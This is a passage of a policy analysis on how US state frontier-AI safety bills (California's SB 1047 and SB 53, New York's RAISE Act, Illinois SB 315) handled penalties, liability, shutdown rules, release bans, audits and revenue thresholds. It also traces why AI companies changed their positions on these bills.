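| **Amended RAISE Act** | $1 million | $3 million | 0.2%, then 0.6% |

The last column uses $500 million, the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, SB 53's maximum fine is 0.01% of that revenue.

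SB 1047's maximum penalties rose with the cost of training a model, while those in the RAISE Act as passed were fixed, so the two bills match only at this starting point. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, SB 1047 would have allowed penalties of $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one, 100 and 300 times SB 53's limit. The companies that expected to train the most expensive models therefore had the most to gain from the lower limit.

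SB 53's $1 million limit on fines applies to each violation, so a company that broke its framework in ten separate ways could owe up to $10 million. The law has no rule for counting violations, and a court might treat a long-running failure as one or as many. The July version of the bill had higher, tiered fines. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the enforcement rules that replaced them "much more lenient" than SB 1047's.

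New York also leaves enforcement to the state. *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* (Schwartz, 2026) notes that the Attorney General can sue over reporting failures and false statements, but the law gives private individuals no right to sue.

Damages may have been a more expensive part of SB 1047 than the percentage penalty. If a cyberattack caused $500 million in losses, enough to count as a critical harm, damages covering those losses would be 50 times the $10 million penalty. SB 1047 did not specify whose losses the Attorney General could recover, so a developer's exposure is hard to estimate, but its lawyers would have had good reason to worry more about damages than about penalties.

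### What the opponents said about liability

OpenAI, Meta, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz argued in 2024 that SB 1047's thresholds and liability rules could stifle innovation and unfairly burden smaller developers, according to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation*. They also complained that the bill regulated models rather than specific misuses.

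Andreessen Horowitz made the most detailed case against the bill. It told Wiener that the bill created a long list of technical duties, each of which a developer could fail to meet, when there was no agreed way to measure AI safety. It called the penalties "massive" and warned that a court might order a developer to shut a model down, cutting off start-ups that had built products on it. The firm also objected in principle to regulating developers, arguing that American law usually regulates technology when it reaches consumers and leaves companies free to research and build before then.

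There is less evidence that liability mattered to OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI mainly argued that serious AI risks were a matter for the federal government, and Meta warned about the effect on California as a place to develop AI. Both could have made the same arguments against a bill with no liability rules. They were among the few companies training models large enough for SB 1047 to cover, so they had a strong financial interest in avoiding liability. That interest is a reason to suspect that liability mattered to them, but it doesn't show that it did.

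The change in the complaints is more informative. Transformer reported in September 2025 that the industry had stopped warning about liability and jail. Companies instead complained that SB 53 would create needless paperwork, expose trade secrets and conflict with other state laws, and they mostly did so privately to Wiener's office. Opponents apparently meant at least some of what they had said about liability, because they stopped saying it once the provision was removed. But they also found new objections. "Some of these folks are just never going to be happy," said Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53. Calvin had an interest in making the opponents look unreasonable, but five business groups did still oppose the much lighter bill outright.

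### Anthropic asked for liability

Anthropic does not fit the explanation that replacing liability with disclosure duties won companies over. On 23 July 2024 it wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it did not support SB 1047 as it stood (Anthropic 2024). Its main objection was to what it called pre-harm enforcement, in which the state sets standards for safety protocols and sues companies that fall short of them, even if nothing has gone wrong.

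The company argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own policy had taken its leaders months to write, and applying it to a product for the first time had exposed many ambiguities. A state agency with no experience of building frontier models could easily require the wrong precautions. Anthropic proposed three rules instead:

1. Developers of models costing more than $100 million must publish a safety protocol, but the state does not decide what is in it.
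2. Before any harm occurs, the state mainly enforces honesty, by making sure that companies publish their protocols and do not misrepresent whether they follow them.
3. If a catastrophe happens and a flaw in a company's protocol materially contributed to it, the company shares the liability, even if someone else carried out the attack.

Anthropic described the third rule as the core of its proposal. It compared an AI model with a laptop. If a terrorist used a laptop to plan an attack, a court would not blame the manufacturer, which could not realistically have prevented it. But developers can train an AI model to refuse, so Anthropic argued that they have a duty to investigate how people might misuse it and take reasonable measures to stop them. It called this approach deterrence and thought it might appeal even to people who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe, because they could skip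 the precautions if they accepted the financial risk.

Wiener adopted some of these ideas in August and said the amendments accounted for Anthropic's concerns, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). The final text made the quality of a developer's protocol relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care, as Anthropic had asked.

On 21 August Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that Anthropic now believed the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain (Anthropic, 2024). He listed the link between liability and the quality of a company's protocol among the bill's main benefits. He still worried that the Attorney General could seek an injunction before any harm had occurred, and that the rules for auditors might be used to enforce standards early. But he expected the burdens to be manageable if the state showed restraint.

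In the same letter, Amodei gave a reason to doubt a law like SB 53. If a law required only transparency, he wrote, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face only public disapproval. He wanted "harder incentives" as well, and suggested stronger liability, private regulators with a stake in preventing catastrophes, or insurance rules.

SB 53 is close to Anthropic's first two rules but omits the third, the liability that Anthropic had called the core of its plan. It requires companies to publish a framework, largely lets them decide what it contains, and penalizes them for misleading the public about it. It also gives them 15 days to report an incident, as Anthropic had requested in July 2024, instead of SB 1047's 72 hours.

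Removing liability therefore cannot have won Anthropic over. The company more likely endorsed SB 53 because the bill no longer let the state judge the contents of a safety protocol, which fits Anthropic's complaint about SB 1047's "prescriptive technical mandates". Anthropic also seems to have become willing to accept less. When it endorsed SB 53, it named three ways to strengthen the law, and liability was not among them. After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, it may have concluded that a bill with new liability would not become law in California.

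Anthropic's commercial position may also help explain why it welcomed a liability provision that other companies disliked. Under SB 1047, each company's safety protocol would have been compared with those of its rivals. A company that spent heavily on safety could expect to do well in that comparison, so the rule would have threatened Anthropic less than a competitor with a weaker protocol. That possible motive does not affect whether Anthropic's argument about incentives is sound.

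### Was SB 53 simply cheap to accept?

Another explanation is that SB 53 required little that companies were not already doing. By July 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic had all published some kind of framework for catastrophic risk, as Anthropic noted in its letter to Wicks. At a summit in Seoul that May, sixteen companies had promised to publish one. The California Legislature said in SB 53 that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough. The bill also let developers put the required transparency report inside the system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks that many companies already release with a new model.

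These voluntary frameworks cannot explain the change in position by themselves, because several already existed when companies fought SB 1047. That bill also required developers to publish a protocol, and the cost of publishing it was nobody's main complaint. SB 53 dropped most of the other requirements, so low cost and the removal of liability are partly the same explanation.

Companies did take on one new commitment between the two bills. By September 2025, according to Transformer, most frontier companies except Meta had signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must write safety frameworks and model cards, which are similar to system cards, but need not publish them in full. A company that had already done this work for Europe would have spent less to comply with SB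 53.

OpenAI's behaviour only partly supports this. On 11 August 2025 OpenAI's Chris Lehane asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency. OpenAI would have had little reason to ask if SB 53 had added nothing to the code. It got only a small part of what it wanted. The final law lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents, but has no similar provision for the EU code. OpenAI praised the law anyway, so it evidently found the remaining requirements tolerable.

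The code cannot explain Meta's response to SB 53. Meta had not signed the code, so it had less of a head start than its competitors, yet it called SB 53 "a positive step". The code may still have made SB 53 easier for OpenAI or Google to accept.

Under SB 53, a large developer can also be fined for breaking its own safety framework, whereas a company that broke its voluntary policy in 2024 mainly risked embarrassment. This gives companies a reason to make their frameworks vaguer, since a vague commitment is harder to break. The law discourages this a little by requiring them to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change, but they can still weaken their frameworks.

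The trade groups thought that even this risk was too high. They complained about $1 million fines for paperwork errors and asked the state to focus on material failures, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They had a point, because companies can be fined under SB 53 for a harmless failure and have no set period to correct it. But $1 million is the maximum, and the law ties the amount to the severity of the violation, so a court should not impose the full fine for a trivial mistake. The groups were also responding to the September text, which had already cut the maximum by 90%, so the size of the fine was probably not why they stayed opposed.

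Anthropic said it endorsed SB 53 partly because the bill made existing practices compulsory, and it feared competition would otherwise erode them. A company that spends months testing a model loses time to a competitor that does not. If the law requires both to disclose what they do, neither can gain an advantage by keeping its practices secret.

This argument works better for disclosure than for safety. SB 53 stops a competitor from hiding its practices or breaking its stated commitments, but the competitor can still choose weak commitments, as Amodei had warned in 2024. The argument also did not persuade other companies to join Anthropic. Those that Anthropic had credited with similar practices would have gained the same protection from less careful rivals, yet none of them endorsed the bill. The bill's light burden can explain why they did not fight it openly, but it was not enough reason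 for them to ask for the bill.

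## How much did dropping audits, shutdown and release bans matter?

Dropping the release ban probably did more to soften opposition than dropping third-party audits or the shutdown rule. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in 2026 for an Illinois bill that required audits, so neither company rejects audits on principle. The final version of SB 1047's shutdown rule required little of developers that ran their models on their own servers. But OpenAI is not known to have supported any state bill that bans releasing a dangerous model.

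### The shutdown requirement

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed by both houses, required a developer, before training a model, to be capable of a "full shutdown" of the training run, the finished model, and every copy or modified version that the developer controlled. The developer had to describe in its safety protocol when it would do this, and to consider whether a sudden stop might disrupt critical infrastructure.

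Under SB 1047, the developer would normally have decided whether to shut down a model. Until August 2024, the bill would also have let the Attorney General ask a court to order a shutdown, or even the deletion of a model's weights, after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Wiener's amendments of 15 August removed shutdown and deletion from the bill's named remedies, according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* by Nathan Calvin, who then worked for one of the bill's sponsors. A judge could probably still have ordered a shutdown, because the final text allowed injunctions and any other relief the court considered appropriate.

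SB 1047 would have placed a separate duty on companies that rent out computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second, which is fast enough to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations in just under 12 days. These companies would have had to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, ask whether they intended to train one, and be able to shut off the machines those customers were using. In a letter of 23 August published by CCIA (2024), a business coalition told legislators that these rules violated customers' privacy and security and could drive them away from American cloud providers. Google and Microsoft had a particular stake in this argument because they sell cloud computing as well as building models.

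#### Copies outside the developer's control

The shutdown rule caused the most alarm among supporters of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and run. Meta released one such model, Llama 3, in April 2024, and the Los Angeles Times reported 20 million downloads by August. A developer can't switch off a copy running on someone else's computer. If the rule had covered every copy, no developer could have published a covered model's weights and still complied.

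The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2024) was already making this objection in March 2024. Wiener then narrowed the rule with an amendment that limited it to computers controlled by the developer or a cluster operator, and excluded models offered under a standard licence open to anyone. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* linked this exclusion to fears that only closed models could comply. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi believed that the bill had never covered other people's copies and that the change therefore only clarified it. CalChamber found the exclusions hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient".

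In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection simplified the shutdown definition. Developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware rather than the model, and the rule no longer covered copies outside their control. The committee assured open-source developers that the models they downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

CalChamber (2024) was still complaining of "kill switches and full shutdown" mandates when it asked Newsom for a veto on 6 September. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* listed the scope of the kill switch among the four most significant false claims that opponents had made. The complaint about downloaded copies was out of date by September, but the bill still contained a rule that cloud companies could object to.

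The shutdown requirement ended with Newsom's veto of SB 1047, and SB 53 never included one. Trade groups objected to SB 53 anyway. Dropping the requirement also made little difference to OpenAI and Anthropic, since a company that runs a model on its own servers can already stop offering it. The original rule was a bigger problem for Meta, which lets people download its models, but Meta was still criticising SB 1047 in August 2024, two months after a committee had exempted downloaded copies. Its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, called the bill "a really hard bill to red line and fix", which suggests that Meta objected to much more than the shutdown requirement.

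### The ban on releasing dangerous models

SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or a modified version of it, would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer also could not have used such a model internally, for example to write software, except for training, testing or complying with the law.

The ban became firmer as the bill advanced. Before the June hearing, the bill required developers to "refrain" from releasing such a model. The Assembly committee decided that this wording arguably required them only to try their best, and replaced it with a plain prohibition. Developers still would not have needed the state's permission to release a model. They would have judged the risk themselves, and the Attorney General could have sued if they got it wrong.

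In its August letter, the business coalition asked whether releasing a model could ever be reasonable if the developer could not rule out later misuse by someone else. The bill's wording allowed for this, because its release ban covered only unreasonable risks. Wiener had also just replaced "reasonable assurance" with the more familiar "reasonable care", so CalChamber's September complaint about "unrealistic guarantees" was overstated.

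Still, the coalition had identified a real uncertainty. No court had decided how much catastrophic risk from an AI model was unreasonable, so a developer would have had to guess before releasing a model that had cost more than $100 million to train. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, made a related complaint in a letter to lawmakers, writing that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models" and "rely on standards that do not exist" (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024).

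#### Why open-weight developers had more to lose

An open-weight developer would have found the release ban harder to satisfy than the shutdown rule. Other people can remove a published model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, or training it further on new examples. The developer would have had to consider that risk before publishing the weights, because it could not withdraw them afterwards.

The Assembly committee supported the bill but acknowledged the problem in June. Under the text it was considering, the original developer remained responsible for a fine-tuned model unless whoever modified it had used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, or 30% of the threshold for a new model. Far less fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. OpenAI had said that its models began to change after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee estimated at about 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). According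 to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as many.

The committee doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across all the fine-tuning below that limit. The August switch to reasonable care eased the problem because developers no longer had to give anything like a guarantee, but they would still have had to test how easily people could remove the safeguards. Meta was worried about future models. The committee estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the computing power at which the bill would cover them.

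#### How the ban disappeared

California's release ban ended with the veto of SB 1047. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in the RAISE Act in June 2025, and it stayed in the bill until Hochul negotiated the rewrite in December. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reported that the sponsors had wanted to keep the ban, but the agreed text required only that developers include a warning in their safety plans.

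SB 53 still allows a weaker restriction on releases. If a large developer promises in its framework not to release a model above a certain level of risk and then releases one, the Attorney General can seek a fine. But the developer chooses the level and can later change it.

OpenAI and Anthropic voiced support for New York's law only after Hochul had secured the removal of its release ban. The ban may have been an obstacle, but the same deal also cut the fines, so the timing can't show which change mattered.

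In August 2024, Anthropic judged that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks even with a release ban in the bill, which shows that it could accept one. There is no similar evidence for OpenAI or Meta. Removing the ban could especially help explain Meta's change of tone, because Meta had complained so much about the effect on open models. But neither company mentioned the ban when it praised SB 53, so this explanation is inferred from what each had at stake.

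### Third-party audits before 2026

Audits were optional in the first versions of SB 1047. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described a plan for the state to accredit third parties that could certify whether developers were complying. In June 2024 the Assembly committee made audits compulsory from 2028. A developer would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a model commercially, so an auditor could have blocked a release by withholding the certificate.

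The version the legislature passed started audits earlier but made them less binding. From 1 January 2026, developers would have had to hire an auditor every year and give it access to unredacted documents. The auditor would have reported violations and recommended improvements, and the developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the report. But developers would no longer have needed a certificate to release a model, and they could have ignored the recommendations, as Anthropic noted in its August letter to Newsom.

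Anthropic's remaining concern was the state's role in directing the auditors. The August amendments had given California's Government Operations Agency the power to set binding rules for auditors, where previously the state could only offer guidance. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) quoted Amodei, who wrote that this could produce "a well-functioning audit ecosystem" if the state handled it well, but that audits might neglect the bill's core safety aims if it did not. Anthropic still narrowly favoured the bill.

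CalChamber opposed SB 1047 in March, three months before the committee made audits compulsory, so audits can't have started its opposition, though they may have added to it.

#### How SB 53 and the RAISE Act lost their audits

The July version of SB 53 restored the audit requirement, starting in 2030, but Wiener deleted it in the amendments of 5 September 2025 to address opponents' concerns. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the requirement had matched the Working Group's emphasis on independent evaluation, so Wiener gave up something Newsom's own experts had favoured.

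Dropping the audit requirement won little visible support. Anthropic was the only frontier developer to endorse the amended bill, and in its support letter, which the committee reproduced, it praised the disclosure rules and did not mention audits. The audits were also more than four years away, so a company that disliked them had time to seek changes before they began. That makes them an unlikely reason to accept or reject the whole bill.

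Early drafts of the RAISE Act required audits, but the text that passed on 12 June 2025 did not, so lawmakers must have removed the requirement after Bores introduced the bill in March. Because this happened before Hochul's rewrite in December, the companies' praise for the amended law doesn't show whether dropping audits mattered to them.

### Illinois kept the audits

Illinois is a better test because its legislators took the California and New York approach and added audits. Senate Bill 315 covered developers with more than $500 million in revenue. It required them to publish and follow a safety framework, report on catastrophic risks and hire third-party auditors to check that they complied. The Illinois Senate passed it 52–5 in May 2026, according to the news outlet Shaw Local.

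OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill. OpenAI stressed the bill's value as a step towards one national standard. Anthropic also asked for amendments, as did the state's emergency management agency, the non-profit Secure AI and Senate Republicans. The amendments specified who could carry out an audit, what it should include and how to protect confidential business information. They also delayed the law from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that it created no civil liability.

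The American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, objected to the audits. Its executive director, Jeremy Kudon, called them an "expensive requirement" for start-ups with few or no lawyers. Companies that small would have been far below the $500 million revenue threshold for audits. Kudon also argued that small companies adapting powerful models could fall under the bill's definition of a frontier model, and that $500 million in revenue would become less unusual as the industry grew. His point about revenue is more persuasive, but a company that reaches the threshold can afford a lawyer.

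TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, raised a stronger objection, that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety without national standards or certification. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, had said more bluntly that nothing in the original bill would stop his next-door neighbour from working as an auditor. The amendments dealt with Curran's point but could not create agreed standards for judging whether a frontier model is safe. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, similarly concluded that California needed to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

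OpenAI and Anthropic had both belonged to TechNet in 2024, yet two years later they testified for a bill whose audit requirement it criticised.

### California's laws on verifiers and auditors

California returned to the subject on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed two bills on independent checks. One of them, SB 813 by State Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a system for approving independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI systems. The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the approval criteria. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, McNerney's office presented the law as a response to Washington's failure to act.

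AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. CIO Dive reported that it also sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the 2025 version, *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, explained that auditors would have to enrol before conducting any audit required by another state law. That version regulated auditors but did not itself require companies to be audited.

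OpenAI and Anthropic supported both bills, according to Byoviral's *Newsom signs AI safety bills backed by Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a short summary that attributes this to Politico. It does not include the dates when the companies announced their support, so it is unclear whether they did so before the legislature voted, when it could have helped the bills pass, or only at the signing.

Even early support would be weaker evidence than the testimony in Illinois, because a company that wants to avoid compulsory audits could still welcome rules that make voluntary audits more credible. The table below shows how much the audit provisions differed.

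| | Who had to hire an auditor | Start | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047, June 2024 version** | Developers of covered models | 2028 | No commercial release without a certificate |
| **SB 1047 as passed** | Developers of covered models | 2026, then yearly | Published report; no certificate needed |
| **SB 53, July version** | Large developers | 2030 | Check on compliance |
| **SB 53 as enacted** | Nobody | – | Large developers disclose their use of outside evaluators |
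| **Illinois SB 315, amended** | Developers above $500 million in revenue | 2028 | Check on compliance; no new civil liability |
| **SB 813 and AB 1405** | Neither appears to require an audit by itself | – | Rules for verifiers and auditors |

### Did the companies change their minds about audits?

OpenAI and Anthropic supported audits in Illinois. Audits may never have been decisive for them, or the companies may have come to accept audits between September 2025 and May 2026.

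Anthropic's record points to the first explanation. It leaned towards supporting SB 1047 when the bill required yearly audits from 2026, much sooner than SB 53 would have. In Illinois, it asked for changes but supported the bill with audits still in it. Anthropic may have become more enthusiastic about audits over those two years, but audits had not stopped it from backing a bill before.

OpenAI is harder to judge because it took opposite positions on two very different bills. SB 1047 combined audits with a duty of care, damages and a release ban. An auditor would have had to consider whether a developer had taken reasonable care, and a critical report could have helped the Attorney General sue. Illinois attached audits to a disclosure law, which stated that it created no civil liability. OpenAI could have opposed the first bill and supported the second without changing its view of audits.

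OpenAI also had reasons to change its mind. Scott Wisor of Secure AI testified that, by May 2026, three leading developers had reported that their models could meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. California and New York had already required large developers to publish safety frameworks, so an auditor would have had a document to check. OpenAI may also have disliked the audits but accepted them to bring a third state closer to the national standard it wanted.

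Evidence from the summer of 2025 could settle how much the audits mattered. If OpenAI privately asked Wiener to delete the 2030 audits, its testimony in Illinois would show a real change of position. If it asked only for other changes, the audits were probably never decisive. But the Senate has withheld direct communications with Wiener's office, and the committee did not say which opponents had objected to audits.

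The first explanation is still more likely for OpenAI, because its known objections to SB 1047 were about federal responsibility and the growth of AI, and there is no public record of it opposing audits in particular. But neither Google nor Meta is known to have taken a position on the Illinois audits, so the testimony of OpenAI and Anthropic doesn't show that the rest of the industry would accept them.

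## What did the $500 million revenue threshold change?

The $500 million revenue threshold did little for the companies whose tone softened, because they stayed above it. Transformer named Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies SB 53 would still cover. The threshold mainly helped smaller developers, though some investors in such companies kept criticising the bill. The threshold may still have softened opposition indirectly, by making it harder to argue that a safety law would crush start-ups.

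### Compute, cost and revenue

A bill can identify frontier developers by the amount of computing they use in training, the cost of that computing, or their revenue.

Compute is the measure most closely tied to the model itself, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. The sponsors of SB 53 told the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection that companies training models above 10^26 operations were spending "hundreds of millions or billions of dollars". *SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites a lower estimate of about $70 million for a training run of exactly 10^26 operations in mid-2024. Few start-ups could afford that, but one with a large funding round could.

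Cost is harder for outsiders to check. The same explainer notes that OpenAI and xAI, the only developers then publicly known to have passed 10^26 operations, had not said what those runs cost. As computing gets cheaper, developers can also use more of it before reaching a cost threshold. At $70 million per 10^26 operations, a developer would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations to reach SB 1047's $100 million threshold. If prices halved, it would have needed about 2.9 × 10^26.

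A company's revenue is easy to determine from its accounts, but it measures the company's ability to pay for compliance, not how dangerous its models are. The threshold also applies with a delay. Under SB 53, a laboratory whose revenue rose from $400 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not take on the heavier duties until 2028.

### How the threshold moved

SB 1047 used both compute and cost to determine which models it covered. When Wiener turned SB 53 into a disclosure bill in July 2025, the bill used only compute, covering anyone who had trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A week later, he agreed to also require more than $100 million in annual revenue so that the bill would not overburden smaller start-ups. According to the Assembly committee, Anthropic had recently mentioned the same figure in its proposal for a transparency law.

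The committee justified the change by citing the Working Group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025). The report recommended using compute at most as a first filter to find developers that might need closer scrutiny. But it also cautioned against the usual measures of company size, so it was awkward support for a revenue threshold.

The amendments of 5 September narrowed the bill by raising the threshold to $500 million, but they also widened it. They counted the revenue of a developer's affiliates, which stops a large company from escaping the heavier duties by putting its AI work in a subsidiary with few sales. They also created lighter duties for frontier developers below the new threshold. Developers below the lower threshold in the amended July version had no duties, so a laboratory with $20 million in revenue gained some,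 while one with $200 million moved from full duties to lighter ones.

New York originally based its threshold on training costs. Under the RAISE Act as passed, according to *SB 53 FAQs*, a developer had to have spent more than $5 million training a single model and more than $100 million on training in total. The Future of Privacy Forum describes the $100 million as annual spending. A developer that spends $40 million a year would pass a running total in its third year but would never pass an annual test.

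Hochul's deal with legislators replaced the RAISE Act's cost threshold with SB 53's threshold of $500 million in revenue. Route Fifty reported that the sponsors had wanted to keep the cost threshold because many AI developers raise millions or billions of dollars from investors while earning little or nothing. The amended law also exempts universities engaged in research.

### Four developers under each rule

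The table below applies the rules to four imaginary developers. Three of them train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of about $140 million:

- an incumbent with $10 billion in revenue
- a well-funded laboratory with $20 million in revenue
- a foreign developer with $200 million in revenue that does business in both states.

The fourth is a start-up with $5 million in revenue. It spends about $700,000 fine-tuning another company's frontier model with 10^24 operations.

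| | SB 1047 | SB 53, July version with revenue test | SB 53 as enacted | RAISE Act as passed | Amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Incumbent** | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties | Full duties |
| **Well-funded laboratory** | Full duties | None | Lighter duties | Full duties | Lighter duties |
| **Start-up that fine-tunes** | None | None | Probably none | None | Probably none |
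| **Foreign developer** | Full duties | Full duties | Lighter duties | Full duties | Lighter duties |

An incumbent like OpenAI has full duties under every rule, so the choice of threshold cannot explain why it preferred one bill to another. A well-funded laboratory with less than $500 million in revenue gains the most from a revenue test, because it can train the same model as the incumbent without having to publish a safety framework, even if it has billions of dollars in the bank.

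#### The start-up that fine-tunes

SB 1047 covered fine-tuning only above 3 × 10^25 operations, which would have cost about $21 million at the mid-2024 estimate. Our start-up uses a thirtieth as many operations.

SB 53 is less clear about whether a company that customises someone else's model has duties. *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post critical of the bill, argues that it has none, because the law applies to a person who has used or intends to use 10^26 operations. A reader replied that the law counts the original training run as well as later fine-tuning, and asked why a fine-tuner would not inherit the original total. The post's reading is more convincing, since the company customising the model did not carry out the original run. The July version exempted start-ups with less than $100 million in revenue, however the operations were counted. The September amendments made the ambiguity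 relevant to these start-ups, because the lighter duties have no minimum revenue. The ambiguity has little practical effect, though, as the law sets no fine for developers with revenue below $500 million.

#### DeepSeek

Route Fifty suggested that New York's cost threshold would have covered AI companies in countries such as China, where revenues are generally lower. The threshold would have applied only to companies that spent enough on training.

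The Chinese company DeepSeek was the trade groups' main example of a risky developer that SB 53 would miss. But when the legislature was considering the bill, DeepSeek was not publicly known to have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations. If it had not trained one, the compute threshold excluded it from SB 53, and lowering the revenue threshold would have made no difference until it did.

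SB 53 does not exempt foreign companies. At the Assembly committee's hearing on 11 September, Wiener said the law would apply to anyone doing business in California, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). He acknowledged that somebody could still "go rogue" and ignore it.

### Did the threshold answer the start-up argument?

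Few start-ups could have reached SB 1047's thresholds, so the more plausible argument against the bill was that it would harm them indirectly. In a heading of its August 2024 letter, published by CCIA, the business coalition stated that the bill was "not limited to large developers". It warned that start-ups would lose the chance to build on the most capable new models, and that this would also hurt small businesses and researchers. For example, a start-up that relied on Meta's open-weight models could have suffered if SB 1047 had led Meta to stop releasing them.

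The U.S. Chamber of Commerce raised a similar objection about open-source models, telling Newsom that developers might find the bill's requirements impossible to meet because such models keep changing, and that a patchwork of regulations would add to the problem. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) kept making the broader argument after the veto. Its *2025 Business Issues Privacy and Cybersecurity Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cited SB 1047 as proof that a bill aimed at "Big Tech" could reach much further.

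Wiener replied in 2024 that he was not trying to cover start-ups, Transformer reported. Ari Kagan, who represented one of the bill's sponsors, said the definition targeted "a very narrow group of developers". These replies were about who had to comply, but the coalition was also worried about companies that merely used the models.

Raising the revenue threshold to $500 million does not help a start-up that builds on a model from Meta or OpenAI, because both companies remain covered. SB 53 addressed the concern about indirect harm to these start-ups mainly by dropping the release ban and the new liability, which left large developers with less reason to withhold a model.

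SB 53 does not exempt open-source developers either. *SB 53 FAQs* explains that the July version applied to large developers whether or not they published their models' weights. It made some allowance for open-source developers' lack of control over copies of their models, since developers would not face penalties for failing to report incidents they could not have known about.

Some groups kept using the start-up argument when it no longer applied to the bill. In July 2025, the Chamber of Progress told the Assembly committee that SB 53's safety protocols would be a heavy burden for start-ups, although the bill covered only developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The group also criticized a "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold" that was not in the text under discussion.

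Investors had a better reason to dislike the revenue threshold, since they want their companies to outgrow it. *More on SB 53* warned of "cliff effects", where a company's costs jump when it crosses a threshold, so it may avoid growing. It compared this with French rules that apply once a company has fifty employees. The post also advised companies to expect California to narrow or remove the exemption later. These concerns could help explain why Andreessen Horowitz welcomed SB 53's provisions for start-ups but still criticised the law.

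### Should the duties depend on a company's size?

CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA argued against a test based on company size, since a small company could build a model as dangerous as a large company's. In their September letter, which the Assembly committee reproduced, they quoted a warning by Chayes and colleagues that such a test could miss developers like DeepSeek while covering large companies in other industries that were only exploring AI.

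SB 53 is unlikely to cover large companies outside the AI industry. *More on SB 53* cites an estimate that about 9,100 American companies, including banks, hospitals and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024. But the law applies to them only if they train a model using more than 10^26 operations. The post acknowledges that most will license a model from someone else because building one is so expensive.

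The objection about small developers is stronger. As the post points out, a frontier model does not become safer because a lean start-up trained it. The post argues that the bill's costs outweighed its benefits for companies of any size, and treats the exemption as coalition-building by Wiener. But opponents of regulation were not the only ones to doubt size thresholds. The research organisation LawAI, commenting on the Working Group's draft in April 2025, preferred compute thresholds, combined with other measures, to thresholds based on the developer. SB 53 partly follows that advice by using compute to decide who is covered and revenue to decide how much they must do.

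The trade groups, however, overstated their case when they wrote that SB 53 covered models above 10^26 operations only if the developer had at least $500 million in revenue. They did not mention the lighter duties for developers with less revenue.

The risk-based test that the groups wanted would also have been difficult to apply, because someone would have had to judge how dangerous a model was before knowing whether the law covered it. In July, CalChamber and its allies had suggested that the bill could anticipate future national or international benchmarks of models' capabilities. The groups said a risk-based test would catch dangerous small developers, but it could also have exempted some large ones. Until the benchmarks existed, a large developer could have avoided the law by arguing that its model was low-risk.

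#### The sponsors' reply

At the September hearing, the committee's vice-chair, Diane Dixon, asked Wiener whether dangerous actors with less than $500 million would be "under the radar". Wiener replied that training at this scale was so expensive that only a limited number of labs could do it. He said he did not want to place the same obligations on start-ups as on "a Google or a Meta or an OpenAI", but that smaller developers would still have some duties. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, also pointed to the new transparency requirements for small developers. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, added that whistleblower protections could help expose dangers that a company would not admit to, according to CalMatters.

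Wiener's reply is reasonable for a company that would struggle to pay for compliance, but less convincing for a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars and can spend more than $100 million training a model. Revenue is a poor measure of what such a laboratory can afford, and New York's original cost threshold would have handled this case better.

### Why would companies that remained covered soften?

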